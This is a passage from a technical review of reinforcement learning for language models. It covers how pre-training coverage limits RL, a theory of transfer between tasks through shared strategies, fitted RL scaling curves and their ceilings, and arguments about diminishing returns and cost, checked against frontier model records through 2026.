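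The coverage principle is that next-token prediction improves this profile even though the profile is not a direct training target. The loss on a piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If the model gives an answer 1/N of its probability in the data, the loss on that answer is log N higher than if the two probabilities matched. A model that misses many answers therefore has a noticeably higher loss than one that covers them, so training steers away from such models.

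A model can have good coverage even when its loss is very high. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is of a rare kind that does not appear among 1,000 training examples. The best-fitting model gives that kind zero probability, which makes its expected loss infinite, even though it misses only one answer in 10,000. The loss on a whole text can also grow with its length, because errors can add up token by token. The researchers' general bound on the coverage profile does not explicitly depend on length. They prove this bound for the model that fits the data best, and show that plain gradient descent can do worse on long texts.

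In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the model's overall fit to the data (measured by its loss) kept improving during training, but its coverage sometimes got worse. At large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than the overall fit did. A developer who picks the version of a model with the lowest loss may therefore get a worse starting point for RL.

Much of an RL-trained model's breadth should therefore come from pre-training. If the pre-training text covers law, medicine and programming, the model starts with some chance of giving a good answer in each field, and RL can raise that chance wherever developers have a usable reward. If good answers are nearly absent from the data, more next-token prediction on the same data won't supply them.

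The proof applies to a model that stays the same between attempts, whereas RL changes the model during training. Chen, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the minimal conditions for RL are unknown. Suppose a task takes 20 consecutive steps, and the model gets each step right half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, which is far too rarely for ordinary GRPO to learn from. If practice on shorter tasks raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the whole task 82% of the time. A model learned the Manufactoria problems with the help of partial credit, which shows that this kind of gradual learning can work.

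### Strategies that tasks share

Coverage helps explain which tasks RL can improve, but not why training on mathematics changes a model's answers about law. Cheng and colleagues connect the two tasks with a simplified mathematical model of how a language model reasons. In it, the language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then uses it to write an answer. Several strategies may be valid for the same problem.

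Each problem x has a fixed list of numbers φ(x), called features, that describe it, and each strategy has its own list of adjustable weights. A strategy's score on a problem is the sum of each feature multiplied by its matching weight. The strategy's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score.

An update on a training problem x_i changes each strategy's weights by some multiple of φ(x_i). Those weights also determine the strategy's score on a new problem x′, so that score changes too, by the fraction

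c(x′, x_i) = φ(x′)·φ(x_i) / (φ(x_i)·φ(x_i))

of the change on x_i. This fraction is the overlap between the two problems. With an overlap of 1, the score on the new problem changes just as much as on the training problem. With an overlap of 0, it doesn't change, and with a negative overlap, it moves in the opposite direction.

The changes from all the training problems add up. Because probabilities depend on the exponentials of scores, adding to a score multiplies the probability:

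π(z | x′) ∝ π₀(z | x′) × the product over all i of [π(z | x_i) / π₀(z | x_i)]^c(x′, x_i)

Here z is a strategy, and π₀ and π give the probabilities of strategies before and after RL. If training multiplies the odds of one strategy against another by nine on a training problem, and the overlap is 0.5, training multiplies their odds on the new problem by three, the square root of nine.

After long training with a very weak penalty for departing from the base model, only the valid strategies remain on each training problem. They all earn nearly the same reward, so the penalty keeps them in their original proportions. On the new problem, a strategy's support is the sum of the overlaps with the training problems on which it is valid. Only the strategies with the highest support survive there, again in their original proportions. If the model carries out every valid strategy correctly, its success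 rate on the new problem is

π₀(strategies that survive and are valid) / π₀(strategies that survive)

### A worked example

Suppose a base model uses four strategies on a new task with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It then trains on two problems, whose overlaps with the new task are 0.6 and 0.3. Strategies one and two are valid on both problems, strategy three only on the problem with an overlap of 0.3, and strategy four on neither. Adding the overlaps of the problems where each strategy is valid gives support of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0, so only strategies one and two survive. Their probabilities become 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43.

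The effect on success depends on which strategies the new task requires.

| Valid on the new task | Success before RL | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|
| One and two | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Two and four | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| One and three | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Three and four | 0.30 | 0 |

The training and the overlaps are the same in every row. Overlap determines how strongly the model's new preferences carry over to another task, but not whether they suit it. Harm is most likely when two tasks look alike but need different methods. The *OMEGA* benchmark contains problems of this kind, and RL made the model worse at the ones about matrix rank.

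The fall to exactly zero comes from letting the penalty shrink towards nothing. With a penalty weight of 0.3 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, strategies three and four keep a combined probability of about 4%, so success in the last row falls from 30% to about 4%. Removing the penalty entirely narrows the model further, because training on each problem then keeps only the valid strategy that was most probable at the start. If that is strategy one on both problems, strategy two disappears too, and success in the second row falls to zero instead of rising. Large training runs often omit the penalty, so the formula may understate how much narrowing they cause.

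### The same mathematics in two models

Cheng and colleagues compared these ideas with their RL runs, which trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The table gives some of the scores before and after RL, in per cent.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
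| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests | Programming | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse | Calling software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA | Questions in a conversation | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
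| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval | Spotting false claims | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

Of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight, both rose on two, and both fell on four. Some of these changes are under one point and could be chance, but the opposite changes on ACPBench, MC-TACO and ToolUse are large. In the theorem's terms, the same training can leave the two models with different strategies because they represent problems with different features and begin with different preferences.

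Some of the changes have a simpler explanation. One ToolUse problem required the Qwen model to request five facts about axolotls. Before RL, it made the correct call and stopped. After RL, it made the same call, then invented further interaction and called the tool again, so the scoring program marked it wrong. The model still chose the right action but didn't stop there. A HaluEval problem is a better example of poorer judgement. After RL, the Qwen model answered in the correct form but accepted the claim that the magazine *First for Women* started before *Arthur's Magazine*, even though the background information dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s.

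The measured direction of transfer can also depend on how researchers run the test. Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both used RL to train the same Qwen model on mathematics from the same collection. The first group found that the model's IFEval score was almost unchanged, while the second found a drop of 6.6 points. On ACPBench, the two groups measured 10.7% and 54.3% before RL, but both measured 65% to 70% afterward. The gain was nearly five times as large in one study as in the other, mainly because the starting scores differed.

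The clearest example of the possible loss of a strategy is a programming problem that asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. For the longest list, checking every pair takes about five billion subtractions, while a program that sorts the list first can finish almost at once. The base Qwen model solved the problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs used sorting. After RL on both mathematics and programming, all 1,024 attempts failed because the programs ran out of time. On another problem, about switching on lamps, successes rose from 0 to 74.

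These results are compatible with the theorem but don't test it. Cheng and colleagues did not measure the overlaps between tasks or predict which benchmarks would improve, and almost any mixture of gains and losses would fit some set of overlaps. To test the theorem, researchers would need to measure which strategies a model uses on new tasks and which of them work, then predict the direction of each change before training the model.

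### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the features stay fixed. In ordinary RL, updates can change every layer of the network, including those that determine which problems the model represents similarly. The overlaps can then shift during training, so no single number relates a change on one task to a change on another.

The list of strategies is also fixed, and each has some probability under the base model. The theorem therefore assumes, and can't show, that RL only changes how often existing strategies are used. If RL creates a new strategy, success can rise even where the formula gives zero.

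The theory also assumes that the training problems are separable, so the model can learn to solve each one without getting worse at another. In the proof, their features don't overlap at all. Cheng and colleagues note that the analysis extends to problems whose features are linearly independent, meaning no problem's features are a weighted sum of the others'. This requires at least as many features as problems, or about 48,000 in their experiment. If training problems conflict, the model has to do worse on some to do better on others. Invalid strategies can then survive training, and adding up overlaps no longer identifies which strategies remain on the new task.

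The formula for success also leaves out improvement in how well the model carries out a strategy on the new task. Practice at mathematics might make every strategy that involves arithmetic more reliable, so success could rise even if the mix of strategies got worse.

Finally, the proof averages over every possible attempt, while a real run samples only a few per problem. The proof's average includes a valid strategy that the base model uses once in 1,000 attempts, but in a real run, rewards for more common strategies could push its probability close to zero before it earned a reward.

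## Measured curves of performance against training compute

RL can teach a model to solve new problems when developers supply suitable tasks and rewards. To forecast how much a longer run will improve performance, researchers plot performance against compute and fit a formula to the points. They took this method from pre-training, where returns diminish steadily over a very wide range of compute. In the best-known RL formula, performance instead levels off at a ceiling, and much of the research is about what determines how high that ceiling is.

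### Power laws in pre-training

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss on held-out text followed a power law. With the best model size for each budget,

loss = (constant / compute)^0.05

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. A model with a loss of 4.00 would reach 3.57 with ten times the compute, 3.18 with a hundred times and 2.83 with a thousand times. The improvements shrink from 0.43 to 0.39 to 0.35, although each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

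Returns under a power law diminish but never stop. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the real curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero, but they saw no sign of flattening in their data. They also tested the models on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia. The loss on these texts stayed above the loss on the training collection by a roughly constant amount as both fell, so a curve measured on one kind of text was a good guide to the others.

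Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model with 5.5 times as many parameters on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They attribute the earlier advice partly to a learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the optimiser's steps during training) that didn't match the length of the shorter runs and so understated what a model can learn from less data.

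"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested whether a smaller model trained on more data would perform better for the same compute. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model, had used the same compute for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test with exam questions from many subjects, over seven points more than Gopher.

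Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula with a floor:

loss = E + a/P^α + b/T^β

P is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because no one can predict a writer's next word with certainty. The other two terms are the loss added by finite model size and finite data, and they shrink as power laws in P and T, respectively.

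Later research has mostly adjusted the details. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter because α and β are almost equal. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that the best ratio is lower with higher-quality text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still sums up Kaplan and colleagues' exponents as a few per cent less loss for each doubling of model or dataset size. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why the loss follows a power law, and splits the loss into components to find which ones produce the trend. The laws therefore describe past runs, and the fit can't measure the risk of forecasting far beyond them.

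### The limit set by available text

If parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, the amount of text must grow with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, and would need about 148 trillion to scale up this way with a hundred times the compute.

If the developer can't find more text, the term b/T^β stops shrinking. A larger model still helps, but no amount of compute can bring the loss below E + b/T^β, so the loss levels off instead of continuing its slow decline. Hoffmann and colleagues expected large, high-quality datasets to play a key role in any further scaling. The data shortage is one reason for the shift to RL.

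### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL performance grows with compute. They measured the pass rate, the average share of attempts that are correct, which can't exceed 1. They fitted an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote, or ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

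Suppose a model starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, an exponent B of 1 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 10,000 | 0.564 | 0.164 |
| 100,000 | 0.596 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.600 | 0.004 |

The model makes half of its possible gain in the first 1,000 hours and improves by less than half a percentage point over the last 900,000. With an exponent of 2, it would reach 0.596 after 10,000 hours instead of 100,000, but the ceiling would be the same.

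A second recipe might have a ceiling of 0.70 and a midpoint of 5,000 hours. Its pass rate would be 0.28 after 1,000 hours and 0.53 after 10,000, lower than the first recipe's both times. After 100,000 hours, its pass rate would be 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the first. Khatri and colleagues warn that short experiments can therefore favour the wrong method, and they advise developers to raise the ceiling before improving speed.

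### The 100,000-hour run

Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 7,400 steps. They fitted a sigmoid curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because early training often departs from that shape. The rest of the run closely followed the extrapolated curve.

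The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645, an exponent of 1.70 and a midpoint of 10,909 hours. These values imply that the model had made about 93% of its eventual gain after 50,000 hours and 98% after 100,000, so the second 50,000 hours added only about 5% of the total gain. The forecast covered a stretch that was already nearly flat, which is easier to predict than a steep one.

It was still a real test, because other formulas failed it. A power law fitted to the same hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. The researchers also repeated a shorter ScaleRL run three times, and the fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015. They treat differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

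Near its ceiling, the sigmoid behaves like a power law, with the remaining gap shrinking in proportion to 1/C^B. With B at 1.70, ten times the compute cuts the gap to about a fiftieth of its size. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with α and β near 0.35, ten times the compute cuts the avoidable part of the loss by only about a third. Pass rate and loss are different measures, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast helps explain why a single RL run can flatten within a tenfold increase in compute, while the pre-training trend has continued over many such increases.

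More compute in these runs also meant more passes through the same problems. Problems that the model solves on every attempt give no training signal, and their number grows as training continues. Some of the flattening may therefore come from a shortage of problems at the right difficulty. Khatri and colleagues define the curve for a fixed model and fixed training data, so it doesn't predict how much new problems would improve performance.

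### What moved the ceiling

Several changes to the training raised the fitted ceiling by more than the margin of error.

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise numbers in the final layer | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| 2,048 attempts per update instead of 768 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, instead of the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 0.710 |

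The first change fixes a numerical error. Large RL runs use one program to generate attempts quickly and another to update the parameters, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so small rounding errors can distort the update. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer brought the two sets of probabilities closer together. Without this fix, a developer could have mistaken the plateau at 0.52 for a limit of RL.

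The loss function, the formula that turns advantages into parameter changes, also affected the ceiling. DAPO's version stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen past a threshold. CISPO, an alternative, limits the token's weight but still lets the model learn from it, and it reached a much higher ceiling in the early comparisons. Even moving DAPO's threshold changed the ceiling, although developers usually expect such a setting to affect only speed.

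Longer answers and larger batches slowed training at first. Each moved the midpoint of the fitted curve from about 2,500 GPU-hours to about 11,000. According to the fitted curves, after 4,000 hours the standard run had made about 70% of its eventual gain, compared with 12% for the run with longer answers. A developer comparing the two runs then would have chosen the standard run, which had the lower ceiling. The larger model did not have this slow start, and it surpassed the smaller model's performance using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute.

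Other choices mainly affected speed. Having one program keep generating text while another updates the model saved a lot of idle time but barely changed the performance ceiling. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of a problem's group, as GRPO does, made little difference compared with not dividing, as in Dr. GRPO.

The effect of a change can also depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice in ScaleRL at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were within 0.02 of each other, even without the precision fix or with DAPO's loss function in place of CISPO. The rest of the recipe apparently compensated for each reversed choice. On the larger model, though, removing the precision fix again made the results worse.

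The level at which performance plateaus therefore depends on the training recipe, the model and the dataset. Once a run has flattened, more hours of the same training will bring little, but a developer may still gain from allowing longer answers, using a larger model or correcting a rounding error. However, Khatri and colleagues fitted each plateau after the fact, and they have no rule for predicting how much the next improvement will raise it.

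### Curves for problems of the training kind

All these ceilings apply to held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Experiments by Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a high score on such problems shows little about transfer. A ScaleRL curve therefore predicts performance only within one field.

Khatri and colleagues also found that the models' scores on AIME 2024 rose with compute. But the runs with smaller batches stopped improving on such outside benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising. A model can therefore keep improving on problems like those it trained on after it has stopped improving on others. In pre-training, by contrast, Kaplan and colleagues found that the losses on different kinds of text fell together.

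In one run, a model trained on both mathematics and programming, and its performance in each field followed a separate sigmoid curve. Adding programming did not measurably change the ceiling for mathematics, which was 0.595, compared with 0.610 when the model trained on mathematics alone. That difference is within the margin of error. The researchers did not fit curves for law, medicine, conversation or any other field without simple verifiers.

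### Larger models and repeated problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied model size much more widely. They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems with GRPO. They measured the error rate, which is 1 minus the pass rate, on 500 held-out problems of the same kind. For each model size, they fitted

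log(error rate) = −k × log(compute) + constant

The exponent k is the learning efficiency. If k were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the error rate by about 21%. Larger models had a higher k, but the advantage shrank as models grew. The researchers describe this with

k = K_max / (1 + P₀/P)

where P is the number of parameters and P₀ is the size at which k reaches half of its limit, K_max. A model three times that size reaches 75% of the limit, and one nine times that size reaches 90%. The gains in efficiency became noticeably smaller beyond 32 billion parameters. At low compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model even outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one, because the same compute paid for more training steps.

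The formula fitted to Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted the efficiency of the largest Qwen model. It also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, although the largest reached only about 50% accuracy, compared with 59% for the largest Qwen model.

This power law has no ceiling below a perfect score, which seems to contradict ScaleRL. The runs probably cover different parts of the curve. Tan and colleagues describe theirs as a period of rapid improvement, and a power law can fit that part well even if the curve bends later. Khatri and colleagues saw this when a power law fitted the earlier hours of their training but predicted a ceiling of 1.0. Tan and colleagues found that the benefit of model size for learning speed levels off, but they did not show that performance itself had reached a plateau.

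They also tested how many times a model can usefully train on the same problems, keeping the total amount of training fixed while repeating smaller sets of problems more often. Using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference, but at 100 times the models began to overfit. With a budget of 50,000 training examples, 2,000 different problems would therefore do about as well as 50,000, while 500 would be too few. Reuse probably works because the model writes new attempts each time, so the training text is never quite the same. RL in mathematics can therefore continue for some time with few problems, but it eventually needs new ones.

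More training compute steadily improved these models at mathematics, the subject they practised, but the gains mostly didn't extend to other subjects. The models improved on other mathematics tests, from school word problems to AIME, but only slightly on programming and science questions. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

### How pre-training changes the returns to RL

ScaleRL takes the model's pre-training as given. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied pre-training and RL together in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess, where models with only 5 million to 1 billion parameters can learn something useful. They pre-trained models on human games from Lichess, fine-tuned them on examples that explore possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used GRPO on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution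 was correct.

Across 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, a lower loss after pre-training predicted a higher score after RL. With the largest amount of RL compute, the rank correlation between the two had a strength of 0.99, so the order of the models after RL was almost the same as their order by pre-training loss. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster during RL. The researchers combine both effects in one formula:

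score = f(pre-training loss) + slope × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

The slope is the gain from ten times as much RL compute. It grows with the number of pre-training tokens and, more weakly, with model size, so the same RL training can improve two models by different amounts.

For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share of total compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. With a small budget, RL started from a model too weak to benefit much, so extra pre-training helped more, but its benefit shrank as the budget increased. The formula predicts a best RL share of about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. These figures come from small chess models, so they don't show that DeepSeek should have given R1-Zero's RL more than 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training.

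The best split also depended on the number of attempts. RL raised pass@1 in every run. For the larger models, however, it left pass@16 almost flat or slightly lower, while more pre-training often raised it. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

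Shen and colleagues used a straight line on a logarithmic axis because most of their runs were too short to reveal a ceiling. They could fit a sigmoid reliably only for the 20-million-parameter model, whose ceiling was also higher when its pre-training loss was lower. If this holds for large language models, a shortage of pre-training text would also limit what RL can later achieve.

Chess is an unusually favourable case, because the pre-training games and the RL puzzles cover the same narrow subject. As a check, the researchers pre-trained a language model with 1 billion parameters mainly on mathematical text and applied RL at 14 points in pre-training, between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Longer pre-training again led to higher scores after RL and faster improvement during it. The experiment did not test whether pre-training on one subject helps RL on another.

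### Straight lines that may bend

Developers of the largest models publish few such curves. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (8 April 2026) includes a chart in which pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks rise in a straight line against the logarithm of RL steps. Another chart shows accuracy rising smoothly on tasks not used in training. Meta concludes that the gains from RL generalise predictably and that RL makes the model more reliable without reducing the diversity of its reasoning.

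The straight line shows diminishing returns, as in the OpenAI charts that Ord analyses. The chart's axis counts steps, and the compute per step varies with answer length, which changed during Muse Spark's training. Meta doesn't say how much the held-out tasks differ from the training tasks, and a rise in pass@16 on the training tasks is little evidence of coverage of new problems. *Life After Llama*, a news article about the model, notes that Meta hasn't disclosed the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods, so outside researchers can't repeat the measurement.

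A line like this may still bend even if it fits the data well, because the middle of a sigmoid is almost straight on a logarithmic axis. In the hypothetical example with a ceiling of 0.60, a researcher who has results only for 500, 1,000 and 2,000 hours could draw a straight line through them, even though the curve eventually levels off.

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
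| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2,000 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| 4,000 | 0.520 | 0.533 |
| 8,000 | 0.556 | 0.600 |
| 16,000 | 0.576 | 0.667 |

The two formulas agree perfectly on the measured points. At twice the largest measured compute, they differ by about one percentage point, which ordinary noise could hide. At eight times, they differ by nine points. To detect a ceiling, a researcher must therefore train well past the compute range used for the fit.

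Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and a sigmoid to the first 200 steps of their two Qwen runs, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and programming. They then extended the curves to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off, so the sigmoid better predicted its average score and its scores on several individual benchmarks, while the straight line overestimated them by a growing margin.

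There was only one run of each kind, so the difference between them may be due to chance. The same researchers' strategy-selection theory doesn't support one shape over the other, because it yields both as approximations over a limited range of compute.

Unlike the tests by Khatri and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, theirs includes forecasts for benchmarks outside the training fields. Forecasts for mathematics were consistently good, but those for programming and planning were less reliable. Scores on individual benchmarks also moved more erratically than their average. A developer could thus predict how another week of mathematics training would affect mathematics scores much more accurately than how it would affect planning scores.

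In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents that weren't language models in two games with randomly generated levels, Starpilot and Craftax. They couldn't reliably extrapolate the average game score to larger amounts of compute. When they rated agents by how often each beat the others on the same levels, the rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and forecasts were accurate at up to 100 times the compute used for fitting.

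Even with the better measure, the best model size in Craftax did not grow steadily with compute, and at one stage it shrank as compute increased. The researchers link this to a known problem in which learning one part of a task interferes with learning another, and they argue against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary RL environments. A developer who adds a new environment would have to measure its curve separately, and whether there is a usable curve could depend on the choice of score.

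## Evidence from frontier models about diminishing returns

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord starts from charts in OpenAI's product announcements and argues that returns diminish steeply. He concludes that RL needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. In November 2025, he forecast that developers could afford one or two more large increases before RL became too expensive to scale much further. The models released since then provide a partial test.

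### Two slopes in OpenAI's charts

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition, one plotted against RL compute and the other against inference compute. With 100 times the inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each factor of ten. With 100 times the RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each factor of ten. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so RL needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain, and going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute.

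The unrounded slope gives a lower figure of about 4,300 times. A later chart, from the launch of o3, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. At that rate, the same 60-point gain would take about 7,400 times as much compute, so the two charts agree fairly well. But the last tenfold step in the o3 chart goes from o1 to o3, so the slope also reflects anything else OpenAI changed between the two models.

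Ord checks the result by comparing how many tokens the models need. With about ten times o1's RL compute, o3 matched o1's scores using a third of the tokens, as the half-slope rule predicts. GPT-5 in turn needed about a third of o3's tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute. However, OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's RL compute, so the tenfold figure has to be inferred from the rule and can't be used to confirm it.

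*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, objects that the evidence is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of the original o1 chart, and the slopes are estimated from few data points. Better methods can also steepen the curve. In one published comparison, which used much less compute than o1, a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL when it was a tiny part of training costs, and that better and more varied tasks have probably made RL more efficient since.

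The slope may also be too optimistic, because it comes from competition mathematics, which suits RL unusually well. Ord says the straight line is presumably the middle of an S-curve. A ceiling like those in the ScaleRL experiments would make further RL less productive than his line implies.

### The step to a millionfold increase

Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. Ord estimates how much RL compute would bring a similar gain. Jones (2021) and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimate that increasing training compute 100-fold improves performance about as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. For the same gain, RL compute has to grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute, so it would have to increase about 1,000,000-fold.

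The calculation in factors of ten is 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6. The first number is the size of a GPT jump, the second converts pre-training into inference, and the third converts inference into RL. Because these numbers multiply in the exponent, a small change to any of them greatly changes the result.

| Inference needed per factor of ten of pre-training | RL needed per factor of ten of inference | RL increase for a GPT-sized jump |
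|---|---|---|
| 1.5 factors of ten | 2 factors of ten | 1,000,000 times |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | about 250,000 times |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 1 | 2 | 10,000 times |
| 1 | 1 | 100 times |

The second row uses the unrounded slopes from the o1 charts. The third shows what would happen if a better recipe doubled the slope of RL, as in the comparison Epoch AI cites.

The conversion from pre-training to inference is the weakest step. Jones measured it in board games, and the trade-off between more training and longer reasoning could be quite different for language models. Some tasks may allow no conversion at all, since Epoch AI points out that RL lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. Ord calls his figure an educated guess, and it could be wrong by several factors of ten in either direction.

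He also estimates that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold by November 2025. By his conversion, that RL produced about one GPT-sized jump, apart from the gains from longer answers.

### Why the first increases were cheap

The argument about cost does not depend on these conversions. A tenfold increase in RL adds more to the total training cost when spending on RL is already high.

| RL compute as a share of pre-training compute | Total before (pre-training = 1) | Total after ten times more RL | Increase in total |
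|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 times |

Ten times as much RL costs the developer 9% more in the first row and almost ten times as much in the last. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was using as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. Another millionfold increase in RL compute would require a million data centres the size of the one that housed Grok 4's 200,000 GPUs.

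He therefore expected ten or a hundred times more RL to bring "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5, after which further increases would no longer be cheap. The arithmetic holds whatever the slope, because once RL makes up half of the training bill, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the developer's budget. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years, whereas o3 came out four months after o1.

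### The record since the forecast

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The table shows some of the models that set records on it. The scores up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, while Bogaart and colleagues give it 169 after a change in the scoring method.

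| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 or 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The index rose by 4.4 points from o1 to o3 and by 2.9 from o3 to GPT-5. Two more increases of either size would have taken it to between 156 and 159. It passed that range in April 2026 and had reached 174 by November.

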